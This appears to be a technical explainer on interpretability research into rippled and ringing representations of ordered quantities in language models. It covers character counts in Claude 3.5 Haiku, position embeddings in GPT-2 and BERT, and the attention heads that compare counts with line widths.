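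### In what sense ringing is optimal

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal, and each argument for this uses a different objective.

| Objective | Best code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Match a given similarity matrix with the smallest squared error | Its leading eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues | Proof |
| Minimise the total squared overlap | Any code that uses all dimensions equally | Proof |
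| Recover correlated features with a linear network | The leading principal components, equally weighted | Proof |
| Balance attraction between neighbours against repulsion | Curves that ring | Simulation |
| Predict the next token | Unknown | None |

The first proof yields ringing only if the target has a narrow enough peak. The second does not determine the order of the values. The third yields ringing only if the correlations make the leading components a suitable set of waves. In the simulation, the points settle into a stable arrangement that may not be the best one, and changing the forces could change the result.

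Gurnee and colleagues write that ringing is optimal "with respect to a simple physical model", which slightly overstates their result, since they show at most a local optimum. They also claim, less carefully, that rippled curves "optimally trade off" the number of dimensions against how well a model can distinguish the values. Proving that would require a measure of how much noise the code must withstand and how serious each misreading is. A tapered code could perform better under some of these measures.

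## Ringing measured in character counts

The most detailed evidence of ringing comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues found stripes in the similarities of three sets of vectors for the character count. Later studies found similar curves in open models, though most examined only the shape of the curve.

### The measurements in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed its newlines and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. They broke each line at the last word boundary that fitted. Each token's character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. By the third line of a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability.

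A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer) predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. If every width contributes the same amount of text, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33 characters, so the typical error is about 4 characters. The activations therefore contain an accurate count, but as in the five-value example, the regression does not show whether the curve bends.

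Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 mean vectors. The first six principal components account for 95 per cent of their variance. The means form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

The upper end of this curve is harder to interpret because larger counts occur at fewer line widths. A count of 10 occurs at all 28 widths, a count of 100 at only 11, and a count of 148 only in text wrapped at 150 characters. The mean vectors for the largest counts may therefore also contain information about line width. This is plausible because Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond to the same counts, about 20 to 45, but depend on line width in different ways.

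They also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count. Each probe is a vector of weights. Its inner product with an activation, plus a constant, gives a score for that count, and a softmax turns the 150 scores into probabilities. After layer 1, the probes have a root mean square error of 5 characters. Six principal components account for 82 per cent of the variance of the probe weights, compared with 95 per cent for the means. Some difference is to be expected, because a good classifier gives extra weight to directions with little noise, even if the means vary little along them.

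The third set of vectors comes from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues picked ten of its 10 million features, choosing ones whose average activation varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each feature has a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation. They used only these ten features to rebuild a curve close to the one formed by the mean vectors, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors.

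### Stripes in three sets of vectors

The cosines between vectors ring within each of three sets: the mean vectors, the probes and the decoders. Gurnee and colleagues also computed each probe's average response to tokens of every count. In the resulting table, the diagonal band widens towards large counts and has two faint stripes on each side.

The two stripes roughly match what truncation predicts. With the cosine eigenvectors for values on a line, six principal components reach three cycles across the range. If all six had equal weight, the positive sidelobes would lie about 57 and 104 counts from the diagonal, and the second would be fainter. Gurnee and colleagues show the stripes in heatmaps but do not tabulate their heights or positions, so the comparison cannot be precise.

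The table of probe responses adds little independent evidence. A probe's score is linear apart from a constant, so its average over tokens with a given count equals its score for their mean vector. If the responses are these average scores, the table contains only each probe's inner products with the mean vectors, plus one constant per probe.

Some of the negative values may arise because the probes average to zero. Adding the same vector to all 150 probes would shift every score equally and leave the predictions unchanged, so the usual training penalty on large weights drives the probes' average to zero. Each probe's inner products with the whole set then add up to zero, so some must be negative.

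Gurnee and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the average from the mean activations. They probably did, because a model's activations usually share a large common part, which would otherwise keep the cosines positive. This subtraction can create a rebound even when the points lie on a line, as it did in the five-value example. The decoders are more informative because crosscoder training does not force them to average to zero. Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of three sizes and found that the features covered similar ranges of counts and that the decoders showed ringing in all three.

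### Two checks of the theory

If truncation explains the curve, a few low-frequency waves should describe it nearly as well as its own principal components. Gurnee and colleagues measured a gap of at most 10 per cent of the variance, which is consistent with this.

This result rules out the possibility that the counts lie on a nearly straight line. On a straight line, a single principal component would capture all the variance, but a wave with one cycle across the range would capture only 61 per cent. However, any smooth curve whose ends come close together would fit about as well, whatever produced it. Given a target similarity matrix, truncation also predicts the variance of each wave, which the Fourier fit does not test.

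The other check compares the probes' cosines across layers. In plots for counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120, the main lobe narrowed and the sidelobes rose from layer 0 to layer 3. This is stronger evidence for truncation than the Fourier fit, because smoothness alone doesn't explain why the two changes would occur together.

The comparison still has two weaknesses. First, the prediction assumes that each layer uses about the same number of dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report these numbers. Second, a probe's weights also depend on the noise in the activations. If later layers remove more noise from some directions than from others, the probes can change even though the mean vectors stay the same. The cosines between the mean vectors at each layer would be a more direct test.

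### Other counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ringing also appears in probes for the rows and columns of tables. Gurnee and colleagues generated Markdown tables, which separate cells with vertical bars, and trained probes to predict the row or column number. In both cases, the similarities between the probes ring, and the probes lie on a curve like the seam of a baseball in the first three principal components. A row number does not depend on the width of a line, so ringing is not specific to line-breaking. As with the earlier probes, however, an average of zero across the probe vectors could account for some of the negative similarities.

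The model also represents the length of each token. For each token length from 1 to 14 characters, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embedding vectors that enter the first layer. The averages trace a rough circle in the first two components and oscillate along the third. These three components account for 70 per cent of the variance.

The number of characters left before the end of the line needs fewer dimensions than the character count. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for values below 40, and two components capture 92 per cent of the variance. They suggest that the shorter range explains the difference. Their explanation agrees with the Fourier argument, because a range of 40 values needs fewer waves than a range of 150 to reach the same resolution in characters.

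### Curves in open models

In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky searched for the same curve in seven open models. They took 1,000 web documents, wrapped them at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer. At the layer where the probe worked best, they averaged the activations for each count and applied PCA. For four of the models, they also measured how the curve turns in the plane of the first two components and estimated the number of characters in a full turn.

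| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Fitted period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 155.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 154.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | 154.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 177.1 |

Counts spread evenly up to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43 characters, so the R² values correspond to typical errors of about 16 characters for Gemma-2-9B, 20 for Llama-3.1-8B and 35 for GPT-2, compared with about 4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best layers also come later in these models than in Haiku, where the probe already works well after layer 1.

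GPT-2 has the least regular curve and is also bad at predicting newlines. Its accuracy ranged from 12 to 20 per cent across the sizes that Sinii and Balagansky tested. Pythia-410m reached 64 per cent, although it is much smaller than GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model they tested. They think the difference comes mainly from the training data, including how much formatted text it contained.

A model can represent a count well and still have a low R². If the count goes exactly once around a circle, R² is only 0.61 even without noise, because the best linear readout is a single sine wave. This could partly explain the R² of 0.491 for Gemma-3-4B-pt, whose mean vectors lie almost entirely in three dimensions.

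### What the fitted period means

The period is close to the line length in the three stronger models. T-Tech gives the period in tokens, but the position index counts characters. The researchers estimated the period by fitting a straight line to the curve's angle against the count. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fit has an R² of 0.983 and a slope of about 2.33° per character, which would give a total turn of 347° from the first count to the last.

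But the average turn between neighbouring counts is only 1.94°, which adds up to about 289°. The turning must therefore be uneven, and faster in the middle of the line than near the ends. A good linear fit is also weak evidence of circular motion. If the first two components are a half wave and a full wave of equal size, the points lie on a parabola that turns through 270° around the origin. For 150 values on this parabola, the same fitting method gives a period of about 170, with an R² of 0.99.

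The direction of the turn has no meaning, because the sign of each principal component is arbitrary and reversing one of them reverses the turn. T-Tech reports that Llama and Qwen turn anticlockwise while Gemma-2 and GPT-2 turn clockwise. The consistency of the direction is more useful. In Llama, 99 per cent of the steps go the same way, compared with 80 per cent in Gemma-2 and 58 per cent in GPT-2. GPT-2 reverses so often that its period of 177 means little.

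Todd and colleagues examined the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B in November 2026 and found nearly the same period, 154.77, again using text wrapped at 150 characters. Three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance in the mean vectors. The first two rotated as the count increased, and the third rose almost steadily. Their probe had an R² of 0.86, higher than T-Tech's, but they fitted it only on counts of 20 and above.

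An ideal helix with a period of about 155 characters explained 69 per cent of the variance in individual tokens' activations within the probes' three dimensions, for counts from 20 to 150. With the range extended to 300, it explained only 18 per cent, because the activations did not make a second turn within those dimensions. The period therefore seems to reflect the range of counts in the text used for the fit, not a fixed unit of length in the model. Repeating the fit on lines of 80 characters would test this.

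T-Tech's study examined curves, not stripes in the similarity matrix, so it is evidence of ripple but does not establish whether there is ringing. The ideal helix has ringing by the usual definition. After subtracting the average, the cosine between its first point and the one half a line further on is about −0.9, while the cosine between its first and last points is about 0.6. But this pattern comes from one slow turn that nearly closes, not from a narrow peak with its faster waves cut off. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two stripes on each side of the diagonal require faster waves than a helix with a single turn has.

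### Stripes in an open model

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found stripes in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their prompts contained three random strings of the same length, between 5 and 49 characters. The model can infer the length from the first two strings and use it to predict where the third will end.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared vectors for the length of the second string with vectors for the current position in the third. Both sets come from inside attention heads that track how much of the string is left. They subtracted each set's average and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets. For two of the three heads, similarity is highest near the diagonal, where the position equals the length, then falls with distance from it before rising slightly towards the corners of the table.

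This supports ringing in a second family of models, although two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study. It is weaker evidence for truncation, because a rise in the corners could come from a single slow turn, as in the ideal helix, and subtracting the averages can make that rise larger. The table also compares two different curves, so it reflects both how the curves line up and how each one bends.

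### How the curve forms during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chaudhari followed the curve through training in a small transformer that learned to predict line breaks in synthetic fixed-width text. The model began predicting accurately during a sudden transition, when an ordered one-dimensional set of vectors for the count also appeared. Removing the dimensions that hold the count had no effect early in training, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the structure formed.

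Chaudhari links the transition to an escape from a saddle point, a place where the loss is nearly flat but decreases in some direction. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss temporarily curved downwards along one. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition.

These results link the structure to the model's ability to do the task, but they do not show that the structure must ring. With a single fixed line width, the model does not have to compare the count with a variable width, and the need for that comparison was one of the main arguments against storing the count along a straight line. A stronger test of truncation would vary the line width and compute the similarity matrix throughout training to see whether the sidelobes grow as the main lobe narrows.

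### Where the measured curves depart from the ideal

The character count has two ends, unlike the circle in Gurnee and colleagues' toy model. On a line, a steadily increasing component should come first if the eigenvectors are cosines and be absent if they are sines. The curve Todd and colleagues found in Llama matches neither case, because its steadily increasing component comes third. Other end conditions might produce this order, as might a separate signal that grows along the line of text, such as the number of words so far.

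The main lobe also widens with the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so any stripes should spread apart towards large counts instead of running parallel to the diagonal. With a narrow band and vectors of equal length, widening would also concentrate the leading eigenvectors at large counts, and plain waves would then fit the curve badly. They fit it well, so this concentration is probably small in Haiku.

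The measured code differs most from the circle model in its eigenvalues. For the triangular band reaching 15 steps on a circle, the six leading components have nearly equal variance after subtracting the average, and the first three hold 54 per cent of the variance of the six. In Llama-3.1-8B, T-Tech found that the first three hold 97.1 per cent of the total variance and the first six 98.0 per cent. This steep drop after the third component acts like a strong taper and leaves little of the faster waves needed for narrow sidelobes.

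Haiku's variance is less concentrated, with six components needed to reach 95 per cent. This fits its smaller counting error, because finer resolution requires faster waves. But Haiku's mean vectors combine text of 28 widths, while T-Tech used only one, so differences in line width could account for some of the extra dimensions.

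## Ripples in position embeddings and other ordered quantities

Two years before the study of character counts, researchers found similar curves in the vectors that the language model GPT-2 uses for positions in a text. The similarity between those vectors oscillates with distance, but the oscillation is weaker or absent in several other models. For other ordered quantities, such as colours and dates, most of the evidence is about the shape of the curve.

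### GPT-2's helix

A position embedding is a vector that a model adds to each token's vector to mark the token's place in the text. GPT-2 learns one for each of its 1,024 positions during training, and its design doesn't force them to form a curve. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) applies PCA to these vectors. In the smallest GPT-2, where each vector has 768 entries, three dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variance, and the points form a helix. The helix is clear in eight of the nine versions of GPT-2 that Yedidia plotted, but faint in gpt2-xl.

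The helix itself is only a ripple. But Yedidia also credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing a periodic pattern in the cosine similarities between the vectors, and the helix accounts for it. If position *t*, counted from the middle of the range, has coordinates (*r* cos ω*t*, *r* sin ω*t*, *ht*), then the inner product of positions *t* and *t*′ is

*r*² cos ω(*t* − *t*′) + *h*²*tt*′

The first term makes stripes parallel to the diagonal. The second is positive when both positions are in the same half of the text and negative otherwise. The stripes come from a single rotation, like those of the ideal helix for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B. They are not sidelobes of a narrow peak, because neither term has one.

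The rotation is slow. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) averaged GPT-2's activations at each position over many texts, subtracted the overall average, and split the table of inner products into cosine waves. The constant, the half wave and the full wave together account for 95.4 per cent of the sum of the table's squared entries, which leaves very little for the faster waves that a narrow main lobe would need.

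The vectors also have fairly stable lengths. Gibson (2025) found that in three GPT-2 models, the lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and noted that stable lengths help a model handle the rescaling before each layer. OpenAI's models also space the first 100 positions more widely and partly use different dimensions for them.

Later in 2023, Yedidia proposed a use for the helix. Some attention heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the previous token, which helps the model copy phrases. The main ones work just as well even if groups of ten neighbouring positions share one averaged embedding. Yedidia explains this by proposing that heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, which builds a second, different helix in the residual stream.

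An early previous-token head then scores each token along the tangent to this second helix at the current position. Later tokens get higher scores, but GPT-2 cannot attend to tokens after the current one, and the head lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token has the highest score.

Scoring along the tangent separates neighbouring positions better than scoring along the current position's own vector, because a cosine is flat at its peak. If the curve turns by a small angle ω per position, measured in radians, the tangent separates neighbours by about ω, while the position's own vector separates them by only ω²/2. For a helix that turns once every 500 positions, the separation along the tangent is about 160 times larger. Averaging the second helix in groups of ten disrupted an early previous-token head, as this explanation predicts. However, the mechanism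 relies only on the local slope of the curve, so it does not explain why similarity would recover at long distances.

### Position vectors in other models

Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, examined the inner products between learned position vectors in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, four related language models. To measure how close a table of these inner products is to Toeplitz, they replaced each entry with the average of its diagonal, which gives the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix, and calculated the share of the variance among the original entries that this matrix explains.

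That share was higher in the second version of ALBERT, which trained for longer than the first and also scored better on language tasks. In most BERT models, the pattern is much clearer for the first 128 positions. BERT trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens, with longer ones only in the last tenth of training. Training therefore seems to produce the Toeplitz structure. But this doesn't measure ringing, because a Toeplitz matrix can have any similarity profile, including one that falls steadily.

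In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) applied PCA to the position embeddings of 12 BERT and ALBERT models. The first ten components account for nearly all the variance in ALBERT base v2 and 53 to 65 per cent in the BERT models. In BERT's word embeddings, the first ten components account for only 10 to 12 per cent. In the ALBERT models they plotted, the first ten position components are smooth waves, mostly in pairs that resemble a sine and a cosine.

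In ALBERT's base model, the dominant waves include ones that complete 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles over the 512 positions. These frequencies do not fit the simplest version of truncation, in which truncating a table where each position resembles only its neighbours would keep the waves with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cycles. ALBERT's code instead combines slow waves for the rough position with fast ones for the details. If those four frequencies had equal weight, similarity would fall to 0.39 between positions five apart and recover to 0.63 between positions ten apart. This strong oscillation was not produced by a shortage of dimensions removing the fast waves.

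Wennberg and Henter compare the ten components to binary digits, since nine digits are enough to number 512 positions. The comparison is loose because ten components in pairs give about five frequencies, and the frequencies above grow by factors of three to five, while the place values of binary digits grow by a factor of two.

A theorem by Song and Zhong gives another reason to expect waves. If a similarity matrix changes smoothly from entry to entry, a few slow cosine waves reproduce it closely. With *k* waves, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/(8*k*)ᵐ, where *m* is the number of times one can take differences between neighbouring entries before the results become large. The theorem explains why the position vectors ripple and have low rank, without any assumption about the number of dimensions available.

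The smoothness depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers written as strings of digits. It was more than 99 per cent accurate on sums like those in its training data, but the similarities between its position vectors were jagged. The ten slowest waves accounted for about half of the squared entries, compared with more than 99 per cent in GPT-2. In a written sum, neighbouring positions can have quite different roles, such as the last digit of one number and the plus sign after it.

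### Which models ring

Luo and Love (2025) made the broadest comparison of the similarities themselves in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*. For each model, they computed the cosine between every pair of learned position vectors, then averaged the cosines of pairs the same distance apart.

| Models | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Strong, regular oscillation |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Oscillation |
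| Galactica 6.7B | Closer to a steady fall |
| OPT 350M | Oscillation like GPT-2's |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | No regular oscillation |
| CodeParrot 110M | Oscillation, but different from GPT-2's |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | A different pattern again |

Galactica was trained on academic papers, and CodeParrot is a version of GPT-2 trained on Python code. If each model were truncating the same target, wider models should ring less because they have more dimensions. Galactica fits this prediction, but OPT does not, since its smallest model lacks the oscillation and the next size up has it. GPT-2 oscillates at every size. Width alone therefore cannot explain the pattern, and Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations are useful or an artefact of training.

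They also tested versions of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles with the text in forward, backward or permuted order. Similarity falls weakly over about 450 tokens, dips below zero and returns to zero. The dip apparently doesn't depend on natural word order. The return to zero is also weaker than GPT-2's repeated stripes. Averages at long distances need particular caution, because 1,024 positions contain only 24 pairs that are 1,000 apart.

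Most current models have no learned position vectors to examine. Llama and Qwen, for example, use rotary embeddings. Researchers can still average the activations at each position. Song and Zhong did this for Llama 2 and for BLOOM, which penalizes distance in its attention scores, and found smooth, low-rank curves in both. Such curves therefore do not require learned position vectors.

But these curves are flatter than GPT-2's. The ratio of the total variance to the variance of the largest component is about 2 in most layers of GPT-2, as it is for a circle. It is close to 1 in Llama 2 after the first layer, and about 1.2 to 1.4 through most layers of BLOOM. Nearly all of the variation in Llama 2 therefore lies along one direction, although a few unusual positions could cause this. A spiral in its PCA plot would account for very little of the variance.

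### The original transformer's fixed waves

The original 2017 transformer used position vectors made of sines and cosines with fixed frequencies, rather than learned ones. A vector with *d* dimensions contains *d*/2 pairs (sin ω*t*, cos ω*t*) for position *t*, and the frequencies ω fall in equal ratios from 1 towards 1/10,000 radians per position. Each pair contributes cos ω(*t* − *t*′) to the inner product of positions *t* and *t*′, so the inner product depends only on the distance between them, and the matrix of inner products is exactly Toeplitz.

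In eight dimensions, the frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The cosine similarity of two positions *k* apart is

(cos *k* + cos 0.1*k* + cos 0.01*k* + cos 0.001*k*)/4

| Distance | 8 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 28 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 63 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The eight-dimensional code oscillates strongly before any training, so we can't infer what training favours from oscillation in a fixed encoding. The code's similarities stay positive here only because the two slowest waves go through little of their cycle over these distances. In a text of 63 tokens, subtracting the average vector would remove most of those two waves and lower the similarity at 28 steps to about −0.9.

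With 512 dimensions, the oscillations of the 256 cosines largely cancel out. Similarity falls by about 0.25 for every tenfold increase in distance, and any rebounds within the first hundred positions are smaller than 0.01. Luo and Love describe the oscillations as a by-product of a design meant to produce the decay.

Learned position vectors use fewer waves than the fixed encoding. Song and Zhong report that the similarities between GPT-2's position vectors are smoother and more concentrated in the slow waves, while the fixed encoding's similarities have a sharp spike on the diagonal. The difference is smaller for BERT. Wennberg and Henter found that ten components hold 52 per cent of the variance in a 128-dimensional fixed encoding and 53 per cent in the larger uncased BERT.

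### Angles and curve detectors

Chris Olah and Joshua Batson anticipated ripples in a toy model of feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces that represent a continuous quantity. The model used simulated angles and appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary notes. According to *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), Olah and Batson suspected that to achieve particular distances between its points, a curve may need a more complicated shape than its topology requires.

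In the Fourier codes from earlier sections, similarity on a flat circle falls to one half at a separation of 60°. The equal-weight code in five dimensions reaches one half at 44°, but its loop has to bend out of the plane. The prediction thus connects ripples to a target similarity profile, although a toy model cannot establish which profile suits a real network.

Curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, are well suited to testing the prediction. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes ten neurons in one layer that respond to curved lines. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together they cover all orientations. Orientation wraps around, so the theory for a circle applies without the complications of a line with two ends.

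Ten detectors leave gaps of 36° on average. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more detectors that fill some of the gaps. Modell and colleagues cite Gorton's later study of the same detectors as an example of a loop. We would also need the similarities between orientations to establish ringing.

Measuring ringing here also requires choosing which vectors to compare. InceptionV1's neurons cannot have negative activations, so the similarities between their responses cannot be negative unless one subtracts the average. The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns for the different detectors can have negative similarities, so they would be a better test.

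### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, to embed sentences containing colour names and every date from 1 January to 31 December. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the relevant part of GPT-2's activations. In three principal components, the colours and dates form bent loops and the years form a winding curve. Months and days of the week in the open model Mistral 7B look roughly circular in two components but weave up and down in the third.

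Modell and colleagues suggest a different reason for the ripples in these plots. A linear map can read a quantity *z* from a simple arc, but the curve must bend through more dimensions for later layers to also read *z*², *z*³ and other functions linearly. A rippled curve could therefore help a model even if no particular similarity profile were the target.

They also plotted the cosine similarity of each pair of colours, dates or years against the squared distance between the two values. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them round the calendar. The cosine falls with distance for nearby dates but stops following it for distant ones. Ringing would cause this, but so could noise or other differences in meaning between dates. For colours and dates, the analysis works best after projecting the vectors onto a few principal components without subtracting the mean. That projection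 is a rank-*k* truncation, so it can add oscillation.

Their main theorem depends only on the similarity between nearby values, so it holds whether or not the code rings. Suppose that for small distances *D* between values, the cosine between their unit vectors is a smooth function *g* of *D*². The squared distance between the vectors is 2 − 2*g*(*D*²), which is approximately −2*g*′(0)*D*² because *g*(0) = 1. Each short step along the curve is therefore about √(−2*g*′(0)) times as long as the step in the value. Adding up the steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the quantity.

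For the dates, estimated length along the curve correlated with calendar distance at 0.97. The years did not fit an evenly spaced timeline, but the correlation reached 0.99 when Modell and colleagues placed each year at the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. If the years ring, their stripes should get closer together towards 1999, whereas the stripes for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are expected to spread out at large counts.

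## How a model computes with a ringing code

A code made of waves lets a network shift every count by the same amount with a single linear map. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads use such a map to compare the character count with the line width and detect the end of a line. The code's sidelobes carry over into the comparison and can cause false matches.

### Moving every count at once

Take the five-dimensional code for 150 values on a circle. Moving to the next value adds α = 2.4° to the angle φ, and the coordinates of the first wave become

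cos(φ + α) = cos α cos φ − sin α sin φ

sin(φ + α) = sin α cos φ + cos α sin φ

The new coordinates are fixed combinations of the old ones, so the same matrix works for all 150 values. It rotates the first plane by 2.4° and the second by 4.8°, and it leaves the constant coordinate unchanged. A move of five values rotates them by 12° and 24°.

Gurnee and colleagues prove that this shift survives truncation without writing out the waves. They start with 150-dimensional vectors *v*₁, *v*₂, … whose inner products reproduce the circulant similarity matrix exactly. Let *T* move every entry of a vector one place round the circle. The vectors are shifted copies of one another, so *Tv*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ₊₁. Let Π be the projection that keeps the chosen waves and deletes the rest. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so *T* never mixes kept waves with deleted ones. The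 order of shifting and projecting therefore makes no difference:

*T*(Π*v*ᵢ) = Π(*Tv*ᵢ) = Π*v*ᵢ₊₁

This requires the cut to keep both members of each pair.

An arbitrary curve need not allow such a map. Suppose a matrix *M* takes each of 150 vectors in six dimensions to the next. If the first six vectors are independent, the first seven determine *M*, which then determines the other 143. Packing points tightly onto a sphere does not ensure that they follow this rule. If the vectors form a closed loop, applying *M* 150 times brings each one back to where it started, so each eigenvalue *z* of *M* satisfies *z*¹⁵⁰ = 1, the same condition that produced the Fourier modes. The loop must therefore be a Fourier code, up to a linear change of coordinates, though not necessarily one with the slowest waves.

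The shift is approximate for the character count because the count has two ends. If truncation on a line keeps cosines without their sine partners, the code lacks the sine needed in the formula for cos(φ + α), but the other cosines can approximate it over most of the range. With the first six cosines, from the constant to two and a half cycles, combinations of the kept waves reproduce at least 96 per cent of the squared size of each missing sine except the fastest, for which they reproduce about 62 per cent. For a shift of five counts out of 150, the resulting error is about a tenth of the squared size of the fastest wave and less than 1 per cent for each of the others.

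### Detecting the end of a line

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can attend to. The inner product of the query with each key is that token's attention score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of information from those tokens.

In line-breaking, the current token holds the character count, and each newline token holds the width of the line it ended. If both quantities have Fourier codes, the head can rotate the planes of one code before comparing it with the other. The score for count *i* and width *w* is then

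*c*₀ + *c*₁ cos(φ_w − φᵢ − δ) + *c*₂ cos 2(φ_w − φᵢ − δ) + …

where φᵢ and φ_w are the angles for the count and the width, δ is the offset as an angle, and the head's weights set the strengths *c*. If all the strengths are positive, the score peaks when the width exceeds the count by the chosen offset, whatever the width is. One head can therefore detect the approaching end of a line of 40 characters or of 140.

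Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this and called them boundary heads. They trained 150 probes for the line width, like those for the character count, and compared the two sets before and after applying a head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, probes for equal counts and widths align best, but their cosine is only about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, count *i* aligns best with a slightly larger width, and the highest cosine is close to 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

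The low cosine in the residual stream means the model stores the two quantities mostly in different directions. The head's matrices map them into a shared space and remove much of the difference between them. These cosines leave out the vectors' lengths, so they show where the scores should peak but not how strongly the head attends.

If the code dilates, a rotation moves every count the same distance along the curve, not the same number of characters. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, a head that aligned 40 with 44 would align 120 with 132. Gurnee and colleagues give each head's offset as an average, which does not show whether the offset grows with the count.

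A model could also get a peak without waves. If it stored both the line width and its square, a head could use the straight-line readout from the first section, with the width in place of the candidate answer. That readout has no sidelobes, but small errors easily change its result.

### Why the model uses several heads

A single boundary head's output is ambiguous because its response rises to a peak and falls again. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, one head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Its output also barely distinguishes nearby counts around the peak, where the response is almost flat.

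Haiku solves this with sets of about three heads that have different offsets. The first head's output changes most at 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 characters remaining, the second's at 10 to 20, and the third's at 5 to 15. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, with the counts of characters remaining evenly spaced along it.

One head in their appendix shifts the other way, matching each count to a smaller width. A line cannot be longer than its width, so the count never reaches the value where this head's attention to the newline peaks. That attention should still be rising as the line ends, which is useful because the response is steep there.

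The model needs several heads to build the count, for a similar reason. A head's output is a linear function of a weighted average, so the output cannot curve much more than the inputs do. Each first-layer head's output lies roughly along a ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

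The final decision needs less curvature because the model only has to establish which of two numbers is larger, which does not require a peak where they match. About nine tenths of the way through its layers, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next token as vectors in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When it adds the two vectors, a plane separates the cases where the token fits from those where it does not. On real text, this plane ranks a position that needs a newline above one that does not 91 per cent of the time.

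Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when it writes a sentence with a set number of words. One head responds most strongly fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle, and a third at the end. All three use the same keys, so any difference in their offsets must come from the queries.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for twisting heads in three smaller models and found that the results vary by model. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among values before and after a head's query map. For indentation in Python code, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma-2 models. But rotating each plane of a Fourier code leaves these distances unchanged, so a perfect shift would score zero. Because the score measures stretching and flattening,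 a low score isn't evidence against the mechanism in Haiku.

### What the sidelobes do to attention

Because the count code rings, the attention scores ring too. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the model's robustness to the softmax, which makes each token's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose the score is the cosine times a sharpness β. A token with cosine *s* then gets e^(β(*s* − 1)) times the weight of a perfect match. For the triangular band cut to rank 5, the sidelobe opposite the peak has a cosine of 0.17. At a sharpness of 5, the ratio is

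e^(5 × (0.17 − 1)) = e^(−4.15) ≈ 0.016

The table gives the ratio at several distances in the same code.

| Distance | Cosine | Sharpness 1 | Sharpness 5 | Sharpness 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 44 | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.002 | below 0.0001 |
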